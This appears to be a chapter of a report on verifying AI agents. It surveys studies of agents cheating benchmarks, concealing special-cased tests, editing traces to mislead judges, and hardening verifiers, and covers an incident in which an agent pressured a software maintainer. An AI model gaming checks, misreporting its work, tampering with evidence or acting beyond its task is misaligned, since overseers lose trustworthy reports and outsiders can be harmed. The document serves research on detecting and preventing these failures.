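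The Gaia2 verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language-model judge alone. That is good accuracy for an evaluation, but it doesn't show that a verifier is safe to train against, because training keeps selecting for high-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that the labelled sample doesn't contain.

The shop could run into all three problems while trying to fix trace D. Suppose it replaces the flag with a better condition, that an identity service has confirmed this customer. If the verifier only searches the service's log for a recent confirmation, a confirmation for a different customer will pass. If the verifier also checks the customer's number but the agent can write to the log, the agent can add the entry itself.

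### What models can do when told to cheat

Some studies instruct a model to look for shortcuts, which measures how many verifiers have a weakness the model can find. Others give the model an ordinary task and count how often it takes a shortcut without being told to look for one. These rates measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a large audit of the first kind in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They told three models to pass the verifier without solving the task on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The models couldn't see the verifier's code. A language-model judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as cheating and the rest as real solutions. On 409 tasks (22%), at least one model cheated successfully. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the figure was 47 of 89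 tasks (53%). People checked the first 49 tasks on which the judge had found cheating and agreed with it every time.

The Terminal Bench figure is less certain than the overall picture. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same project, reports cheating on only 13 of the 89 tasks, and on 323 of 1,968 tasks overall. Both papers report the same 3,632 cheating runs and the same 238 exploitable tasks from one of the five benchmarks, so the difference probably comes from a different way of counting tasks that appear in several Terminal Bench collections, rather than from new attacks.

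Many of the shortcuts worked because what the verifier checked differed from the condition it was meant to confirm. They included fake versions of required software, comments containing the words used in a text search, and reports with answers written in advance. Some tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one would have left the others open.

### What models do without being told

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs from ordinary evaluations. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent did not do what the task intended. They count it as a violation only if evidence shows that the agent knowingly used a shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. A second language-model judge challenges each verdict, and a third settles disagreements. Two human reviewers agreed on 31 of 39 sampled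 runs, and the judges matched the human verdict on all 31.

The table shows the share of passed tasks with at least one violation. SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a later version of the command-line benchmark.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% (12 of 49) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% (36 of 49) | 1% (1 of 67) |
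| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% (4 of 36) | 3% (2 of 67) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% (2 of 104) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% (71 of 104) | 13% (10 of 78) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0 of 96) | 0% (0 of 68) |

The high figures on SWE-Bench Pro come mostly from cases where the agent copied the official repair from the project's version history. The benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can work out the repair itself, and passing the tests no longer shows that. A company that only wants its bug fixed might not mind, because the copied code works.

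We can't tell how much of the recent fall is due to changes in the models. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet and the version history, so some agents may have had fewer chances to cheat. The newer models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains little of the fall for Claude. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation on 24 (67%).

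Unearned passes can also make a better model look worse. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (74%), and Fable 5.1 passed 36 (51%). Without the passes that involved violations, Fable 5 has 13 (19%) and Fable 5.1 has 32 (46%). Removing them may be unfair to Fable 5, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found the answers.

An agent can get an unearned pass without cheating. GPT-5.1 Codex had only two violations on SWE-Bench Pro, but in another 29 of its 104 passes the verifier accepted inadequate work, with no good evidence that the model had deliberately taken a shortcut.

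*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) makes cheating easier to measure by planting shortcuts in text-based games, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code. A program records whether the agent uses one. Each run consisted of three games. Without being told to cheat, twelve models did so in an average of 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Opening the answer file counts as cheating even if the agent doesn't use the answer, so some of these cases may only be curiosity. In separate tests, most models took more shortcuts as the games got harder, and explicitly banning cheating reduced the rate but not to zero.

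Another approach is to set tasks that an honest agent can't pass. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions or each other. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass came from code that treated the faulty test as a special case.

The models rarely mentioned what they had done unless asked. The main experiment had 55 such passes, and Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 while working. When the researcher then asked for a final report on what had changed and why, the models admitted the special case in all 55. The request invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know, and all the tasks were small, so the result may not hold for less open questions or longer work.

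### Do more checkpoints make gaming harder?

Ten checkpoints may be harder for an agent to fake than one, depending on how the designer scores them and where the evidence is stored.

Suppose that an agent does no work and has a 0.2 chance of forging each of ten checkpoints, independently of the others. The chance that it forges all ten is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. The chance that it forges at least one is

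1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

An agent that does none of the work almost never gets credit if it has to pass every checkpoint. If it is scored by the share of checkpoints it passes, it gets some credit in 89% of runs and averages 0.2. Adding more checkpoints of the same kind, even up to 100, doesn't lower that average.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the verifier reads all ten conditions from one database, an agent that can write to the database may be able to forge all of them at once. Suppose the agent has a 0.2 chance of getting write access.

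| | Ten independent checkpoints | Ten checkpoints in one database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of forging all ten | 0.00001% | 20% |
| Chance of forging at least one | 89% | 20% |
| Average partial score | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An all-or-nothing score is harder to forge when an agent would have to tamper with more separate places. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints, and the agent has an independent 0.2 chance of gaining access to each database they rely on. If every checkpoint has its own database, the agent can forge all ten about one time in ten million. If five checkpoints rely on one database and five on another, it can forge all ten 4% of the time. If all ten share one database, it can do so 20% of the time, which is about two million times more often than with ten separate databases.

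Storing checkpoint records in separate places doesn't guarantee that the checkpoints are independent, because the same agent chooses whether to tamper with each record. Roth and colleagues had models play runs of ten word games, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. An agent willing to forge one checkpoint may be much more likely than average to try to forge the next.

The one-in-ten-million figure also assumes that the agent forges every checkpoint. A capable agent might complete nine honestly and need to forge only the tenth. Its chance of a perfect score is then 20%, however many easy checkpoints the designer adds. Ghosh's results fit this. Sonnet cheated on 39 of 90 tasks when one test had the wrong expected answer and a single special case was enough to pass. It passed none of 90 when the tests contradicted each other, which a single special case couldn't satisfy.

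Partial scores also make forgery easier to learn during training. If each of ten checkpoints earns a tenth of the reward, an agent that forges one is rewarded immediately and can learn to forge the others one at a time. When only a complete run earns a reward, an agent that has to forge all ten independently will almost never discover how. But all-or-nothing rewards also make honest work harder to learn, which is why trainers add checkpoint rewards.

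### Attacking verifiers to repair them

A designer can look for these weaknesses before an agent finds them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues automated the search with language models. Their method works as follows:

1. It moves the verifier into a separate environment that the agent can't change, and copies over only the files the verifier needs.
2. One model, which can read the verifier's code, tries to pass without doing the task.
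3. If it succeeds, another model proposes a repair.
4. The method rejects the repair if it changes what the task requires, blocks a known honest solution, or stops a fresh agent from solving the task honestly.
5. The attacking model tries again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the attacks and repairs on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and stronger models were then told to attack the results. The table shows the success rates for Claude Opus 5. In the last three columns, Opus was instructed to cheat, so those rates don't estimate how often it would cheat in ordinary use.

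| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks, code hidden | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Verifier moved | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the verifier blocked most of the published exploits, but it made almost no difference to an attacker that could read the code. Repeated repair helped in both cases, though an attacker with the code still succeeded nearly two thirds of the time. The hardened tasks are therefore much safer if the code stays secret, which is difficult for a public benchmark.

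Repeating the cycle of attack and repair also helps. After a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, Opus still succeeded in at least 72.5% of attempts with the code visible, compared with 63.1% after repeated repair. A repair can create a new weakness that attacks on the old version won't reveal.

The tests in step 4 protect honest agents. Without them, the repairs blocked slightly more attacks, but Opus's success at honest work fell to 71.2%. A verifier that rejects everything would block every attack but be useless, so a report on hardening needs to give both the attack rate and the success rate for honest work.

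Luo and colleagues show why rerunning a known exploit isn't enough to test a repair. In one software task, a repair removed the solution from the version history, so the recorded shortcut stopped working. But a copy of a protected test remained elsewhere, and in one of seven new attempts the agent found and read it. After the researchers removed that copy too and reran the task, the agent never reached the protected material, and in one attempt it solved the task honestly.

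In another task, agents had to build a computer model of an industrial robot, and three AI models each found a ready-made description online. They used different websites, so blocking one would not have been enough. After the researchers cut off internet access, only one of nine new attempts passed, and it did so without cheating. These case studies cover only three tasks, but they suggest that designers should test whether agents can still reach the protected information by any route and whether they can complete the task without it.

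### Hidden checks and running systems

Designers can also make shortcuts harder by testing agents on cases they can't predict. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives coding agents chains of 5 to 15 large requests on the same software. Many steps include public tests that the agent can run as it works, but most verifiers grade it on different, hidden cases. An agent that only fits its code to the public tests will probably fail.

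Hidden cases also catch honest mistakes. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but misunderstood a rule for laying out web pages. Two public tests and 22 hidden ones covered this part of the rules.

For tasks about speed, the verifier also changes the inputs each time it runs the code. Before the designers added this protection, a test submission that stored and reused earlier answers appeared to be 194 times faster than the original code, while the reference solution, which did the real work, was 38 times faster.

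Hiding a check doesn't help if the condition itself is weak. The models in the terminal audit got around 22% of the verifiers even though they couldn't see the verifiers' code. If the shop hid its rule about the "verified" flag, an agent could still guess that setting the flag was worth trying.

Testing the system is often better than reading a file that describes it. To check whether an agent has upgraded a web application, Zeng, Liu and Lin start the application and query its version number instead of reading the version listed in its configuration. They also look for warnings about outdated code inside the running program, because an agent could switch off the displayed warnings without fixing anything. In the refund example, the shop could confirm the payment with the bank instead of reading the agent's entry in a refund table.

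The designers attacked their own verifiers during development and confirmed that each new check blocked the attack that prompted it. They don't report the overall rate of gaming before and after adding the checks, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Luo and colleagues' cases are a reason for caution, since a check can block a recorded attack and still miss another.

### Evidence the agent cannot edit

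None of these checks is reliable if the agent can change the result. In an early version of *Multi-step SWE*, a background process could overwrite the file that held the score. The verifier now sends the score through a channel that the agent's code can't write to. It also rebuilds the software from its source and stops the agent's processes before calculating the result.

An agent's own account of its work is also weak evidence, even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *Multi-step SWE*, the verifier failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning any problems, compared with 65% of all steps.

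Ghosh tested a stricter arrangement in which the agent works in a sealed environment while a program outside it records and signs every tool call, so that later changes to the record are detectable. Hidden tests then run on a copy of the files made after the agent has stopped. In three runs, Sonnet changed a test so that it would pass, ran it and then restored the original. The record showed this edit, which left no trace in the final files.

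Cheating can be hard to recognise even in a trustworthy record. Fixed rules applied to the record caught only 27 of the 55 special-case passes in the main experiment, because many of the special cases looked like ordinary code. A language-model judge caught all 55, and both methods flagged five of 202 honest passes. The judge was Sonnet 5.5, from the same family as the agents, so another judge might do worse.

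An agent can also mislead a judge by editing the trace the judge reads. In a scripted demonstration, an agent sent a password to an outside address and then removed the evidence from its own copy of the trace. A simple keyword program, standing in for the judge, missed the leak in the edited copy but caught it in a copy the agent couldn't reach. When Ghosh gave Sonnet the same opportunity in 40 runs, it never edited its trace. With so few runs, the true rate of tampering could still be as high as about 9%.

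Some deterrents need no change to the verifier. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks under the ordinary instructions. It cheated on eight when told that an AI would review its work, six when told that a person would, and six when told only that the session was recorded. When told not to write special cases for tests, it cheated on one. Its success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. The effect on other models is unknown, and training could weaken it if ignoring the warnings earned more reward.

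Asking for a final report also takes little effort, but if a developer penalised agents for admitting shortcuts, the agents might learn not to report them. Google accidentally penalised written reasoning, which had much the same effect.

For the refund agent, the simplest protection is to remove its permission to edit the "verified" flag. The identity service would set the flag after checking the customer, and the verifier would read the service's log and match the customer's account number. The agent could no longer pass the checkpoint by writing to the customer's record. It could still try to deceive the identity service, so the shop would need to test that service by attacking it as well.

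## What happens between checkpoints

The shop's specification accepts trace E, in which the refund agent sends the customer's data to an outside address between two checkpoints. It would also accept the run if the agent had instead deleted another customer's account or done nothing.

Under a checkpoint specification, the verdict on a run depends only on which checkpoints the agent passed and the order in which it first passed them. With four checkpoints, at most four moments affect the verdict, however long the run is. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, or about 12 for each checkpoint.

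The benchmark's designers give the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, with a verifier that checks only whether the route passes through certain waypoints. A driving route through the same waypoints would pass. Adding waypoints would help only in places cars can't go, such as a footpath. Where the road and the pavement run side by side, no number of waypoints can distinguish the two routes, because a position on a map doesn't show how someone got there. The verifier has to check the mode of travel itself.

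### Correct results from broken procedures

*Beyond Task Completion* measures how often agents reach the right result while breaking a rule, using a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. A GPT-5 judge read full records of runs on τ-bench's simulated support desks, together with the company's policy, and decided whether the agent:

- followed the policy in its actions;
- described the policy correctly;
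- did what it claimed to have done;
- reported data as its tools had returned them;
- respected the customer's stated wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

A successful run counts as clean if it meets all six conditions and as a corrupt success otherwise. The table gives both kinds of success rate for three models.

| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, clean | Airline, all successes | Airline, clean |
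|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the task. Mistral beat Kimi on the retail tasks by the ordinary measure, but did worse when only clean successes counted.

Many of the faults were things the agents said, which a check on the database can't detect. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member of an airline's loyalty scheme. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a note calling the customer a Gold member. The database hadn't changed, so the run earned full marks. A colleague who trusted the note might have paid compensation that the airline didn't owe.

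Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report an even higher rate. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions, then checks traces against those rules. They tried it on τ²-bench, an extended version of τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect reward (83%).

Many of these violations were trivial. Of Claude's 723 recorded violations, 449 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which a shop might reasonably not care about. Other violations were more serious. Claude sometimes did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, and another model, o4-mini, seven times changed an account without the required identity check. The 83% therefore measures how often Claude disobeyed its instructions and is a poor guide to how often it did anything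 harmful.

### How far to trust these figures

The judge's false alarms don't change these rates much. People read all 131 corrupt successes that the GPT-5 judge had found on the airline tasks and confirmed 124 (95%). If the judge was equally reliable on the retail tasks, the range of 27–78% falls only to about 26–74%. But people checked only runs that the judge had flagged, so their review can't show how many corrupt successes the judge missed. That matters most for GPT-5, which had the lowest rate of corrupt success and was grading its own runs.

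Faults in the tasks are a bigger worry. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In nine of those 25, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, so an agent might have to break a rule to get full marks.

Still, such tasks probably explain only a small part of the corrupt successes, because agents rarely passed the flawed tasks reliably. Across 13 models, agents passed an average of 20.8% of tasks five times out of five. That average rose to 40.0% when Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed half of the tasks, so it was only about 1.6% on the flawed half. Occasional passes may have been more common.

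The simulated customers also caused some apparent violations. In one run, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, but the policy didn't allow it. The agent refused, found another flight for $186 and asked for confirmation. The customer agreed, but the same message contained the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent couldn't book the flight. The judge recorded a broken promise. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the benchmark would have failed the run for changing the database.

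Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) avoid most of these problems in *BABA-Bench*. They built 47 simulated cases from real ones in which an advocate helped a patient get care, for example by working out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. A program checks every action as the agent takes it, and the grading uses no language model. Before accepting a case, they confirmed that at least one route reached every required outcome without breaking a rule.

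Agents reached all the outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). Most of these violations were substantive. In 164 of the 254 runs, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Across the whole experiment, 82% of permission failures concerned the patient's consent.

A few cases may contain rules that are unreasonably hard to discover. In seven of the hardest cases, all 52 runs that reached every outcome broke a rule, and runs of the same case nearly always missed the same permission. Without those seven cases, 23% of the runs that reached every outcome (202 of 869) would still have broken a rule. The true rate could be higher than 28%, because the grade leaves out 134 rules of conduct that require a judgement about the conversation.

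Successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents don't seem to have been breaking rules to save effort. Agents broke a rule in 11% of successful runs on the easiest cases and 45% on the hardest, so the final result is a less reliable guide to conduct when the work is difficult.

One of these runs shows how a checkpoint can miss a violation even if it covers the right subject. A patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact a primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and cited the earlier consent, which didn't cover the clinic. This run would have passed a specification that required "patient has consented" before "appointment booked", because a checkpoint has to hold only once, while the agent needs consent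 each time it shares information with someone new.

An agent can also act far outside its task. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-range test in July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

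AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the rate may not apply to ordinary use. But a score for progress through a simulated network wouldn't reflect any of these actions. AISI discovered them because its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

### Measuring what a specification misses

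The easiest way to look for gaps is to compare the specification with the written policy. Sharma and colleagues picked ten passages from agents' instructions and found that AgentPex had captured nine of them. With such a small sample, the true share could be as low as about 55%. The comparison also can't reveal anything the policy leaves out.

Engineers who verify computer chips have a similar problem, because a design may satisfy every formula only because the formulas require too little. In the 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM developed a check for formulas that pass vacuously. Take the formula

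G(paid → F confirmed),

which means that a confirmation must follow every payment. Any run without a payment satisfies it. To find out whether the second half matters, replace "F confirmed" with "false" and test the recorded runs again. If no verdict changes, none of the passes is evidence that the agent confirms its payments.

Hana Chockler, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi developed ways to measure coverage by changing the design while keeping the formulas fixed. If flipping a fact in one state from true to false, or the reverse, leaves every formula true, the formulas don't cover that fact in that state.

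We apply this to trace A, the compliant refund run, which has five states including the starting one. The table shows how many of the five possible flips of each fact would make the checkpoint specification reject the run. The last fact, *leaked*, is false throughout trace A and doesn't appear in the specification.

| Fact | Flips that change the verdict |
|---|---|
| *verified* | 0 of 5 |
| *eligible* | 1 of 5 |
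| *refunded* | 4 of 5 |
| *told* | 5 of 5 |
| *leaked* | 0 of 5 |

*Verified* gets a zero even though the specification requires verification. Trace A verifies the customer two steps before the refund, so a delay of one step does no harm, and a later lapse doesn't matter because only the first time a fact becomes true counts. If the shop wants the customer to be verified at the moment of payment, the test has found a gap. The zero for *leaked* reflects the gap in trace E, which the test finds only because someone thought to record leaks as a fact.

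An insertion test looks for gaps more directly:

1. Take a run that should pass.
2. Write a short segment of behaviour that should make any run fail.
3. Insert the segment at each point in the run, one point at a time, and record the verdicts.
4. Calculate coverage as the share of the altered runs that the specification rejects.
5. Repeat the test with harmless segments, to measure false alarms.

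Trace A has five places where a step could be inserted: before the first step, between consecutive steps, and after the last. The next table shows at how many of these places each version of the shop's specification would reject the altered run. The "ban on leaks" makes a leak a forbidden event. The "limit on changes" lets the agent change only the customer's "verified" flag, the order's eligibility, one refund and one message.

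| Inserted segment | Checkpoints only | With ban on leaks | With limit on changes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send customer data to an outside address | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Delete another customer's order | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pay an extra refund of the same amount | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Read an unrelated customer's file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coverage of harmful segments** | **10%** | **35%** | **50%** | **75%** |
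| Correct the customer's address on request (harmless) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The checkpoints catch the extra refund only if it comes before verification or before the eligibility check. If it comes later, they miss it and the customer gets paid twice. The limit on changes catches the extra refund whenever it comes, but it also rejects every run in which the agent corrects an address.

These percentages depend on the list of segments. If the shop had left out the last harmful segment, the full specification would have scored 100%. Segments drawn from real incidents are better than segments written by the person who wrote the specification, who is likely to overlook the same things in both.

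### Adding more checkpoints

Adding checkpoints shortens the gaps between them, but they catch a violation only if it prevents a checkpoint from being reached or changes the order in which checkpoints are reached. The shop could sensibly also require the customer to confirm the amount before the refund, but that would not catch the data leak, the deleted order or the unrelated file.

Extra checkpoints are most useful when the missing rules concern order. *PolicyGuide* (2026) checked agents on telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench against a list of required conditions and their order, which two of its researchers drafted independently and then reconciled. The conditions included identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it, and checking the result at the end. A standard agent reached the right outcome and met every condition in 17.5% of runs. The paper's own system,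 which guides the agent through the workflow, did so in 56.2%.

A longer list also rejects more valid runs. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists for research questions. One question asked for the total points scored by the drivers over 28 in a Formula 1 race, and its checklist required the agent to add up the points with a code tool. GPT-4.1 did the research and found the right answer, but lost marks because it added the numbers itself. GPT-4.1-mini got the wrong answer but scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure.

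Gritta and colleagues defend the penalty because the step was mandatory, and it might need to be in a hospital or a bank. They also recommend giving riskier steps more weight, and acknowledge that writing questions that are precise but still allow different routes is tricky. A strict pass-or-fail rule leaves less room for error. If each extra checkpoint wrongly rejected 1% of valid runs, independently of the others, 30 extra checkpoints would reject 26% of valid runs.

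### Ruling out harm

Forbidding certain events leaves the agent free to do the rest of the task in any way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, accepts any sequence of actions that produces the required result without causing a forbidden effect, such as a duplicate support ticket, an ineligible refund or the disclosure of confidential information about a hotel's partners.

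An attempt can also count as a forbidden event even if it left no trace in the final result. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives the example of a code repair that passes every test, although the agent had earlier tried to write to a protected file. This run scores 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for its process and 1 for its evidence, and the benchmark multiplies these scores to get 0. A repair that passes the tests also gets 0 if the agent never tested the version it submitted, because it scores 1 for the goal and the process but 0 for evidence.

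Forbidding events works only if someone foresees them. Before its July incident, AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, partly because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Even a careful list for a cyber-range test might not have included "do not invent people to put pressure on a software maintainer".

A designer can also limit side effects by listing the changes that the task allows and rejecting any others, without having to predict each kind of damage. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, checks for collateral damage this way by looking for unexpected changes to the apps' data.

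On a real computer, such a list is much harder to write because logs, temporary files and caches change constantly. On some tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* uses narrower checks for severe side effects, such as exposed credentials, damaged documents and new administrator rights. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project but included a file containing a secret key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB free and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

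Limits on side effects also miss harm that changes no record the verifier reads. For example, an agent can look through an unrelated customer's file without changing the shop's database. To catch that, the shop would have to log what the agent reads and sends out, and write rules about both.

### Reading whole traces

A person who reads the full trace can notice harm that nobody had listed. *OSWorld 2.0* analysed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents had bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them, for example by changing system settings or forcing applications to close. One agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

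Reading every trace is rarely practical, but we can calculate how many a reader needs to sample. If a fault is present in a share p of all runs, the chance that a random sample of n runs contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, a reader must read 299 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes per trace, that takes about 50 hours. This assumes that the reader never overlooks the fault. The table shows how the required sample grows for rarer faults and less attentive readers.

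| Share of runs with the fault | Runs to read if readers always notice | Runs to read if they notice half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

AISI's incident would have been relatively easy to find this way. Reading 30 of the 122 runs at random would have given about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten with unsanctioned actions, but only a 25% chance of including any particular run, such as the one with the malicious code. A reader would still find the fault only after the event. AISI has since added monitoring during evaluations, as it reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

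Language models make reading traces much cheaper. AgentPex costs about $0.019 per trace, not counting the initial extraction of rules, so it could check 299 traces for less than $6 and 100,000 for about $1,900. But it checks only the rules it extracts from the agent's instructions, so it could miss the same things as a checkpoint list drawn from those instructions. Sharma and colleagues also warn that frequent minor alerts could make people miss important ones.

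Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading some traces to see what happens, and only then writing precise criteria for a model to apply. People should then check the model's labels on traces that weren't used to write the criteria. For rare and serious events, such as a deleted database, they advise accepting more false alarms, which a person can quickly dismiss, to avoid missing a case.

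In their own study, this kind of reading revealed a difference that was not visible in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally reliable on τ-bench's sound airline tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a simulated customer pressed for something against the rules.

A shop could have a model read every refund trace and ask people to read a random sample of the ones it cleared. If the people read 299 and found nothing wrong, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared runs contained a fault these readers would have recognised. That holds only if the traces are complete and the agent could not edit them.
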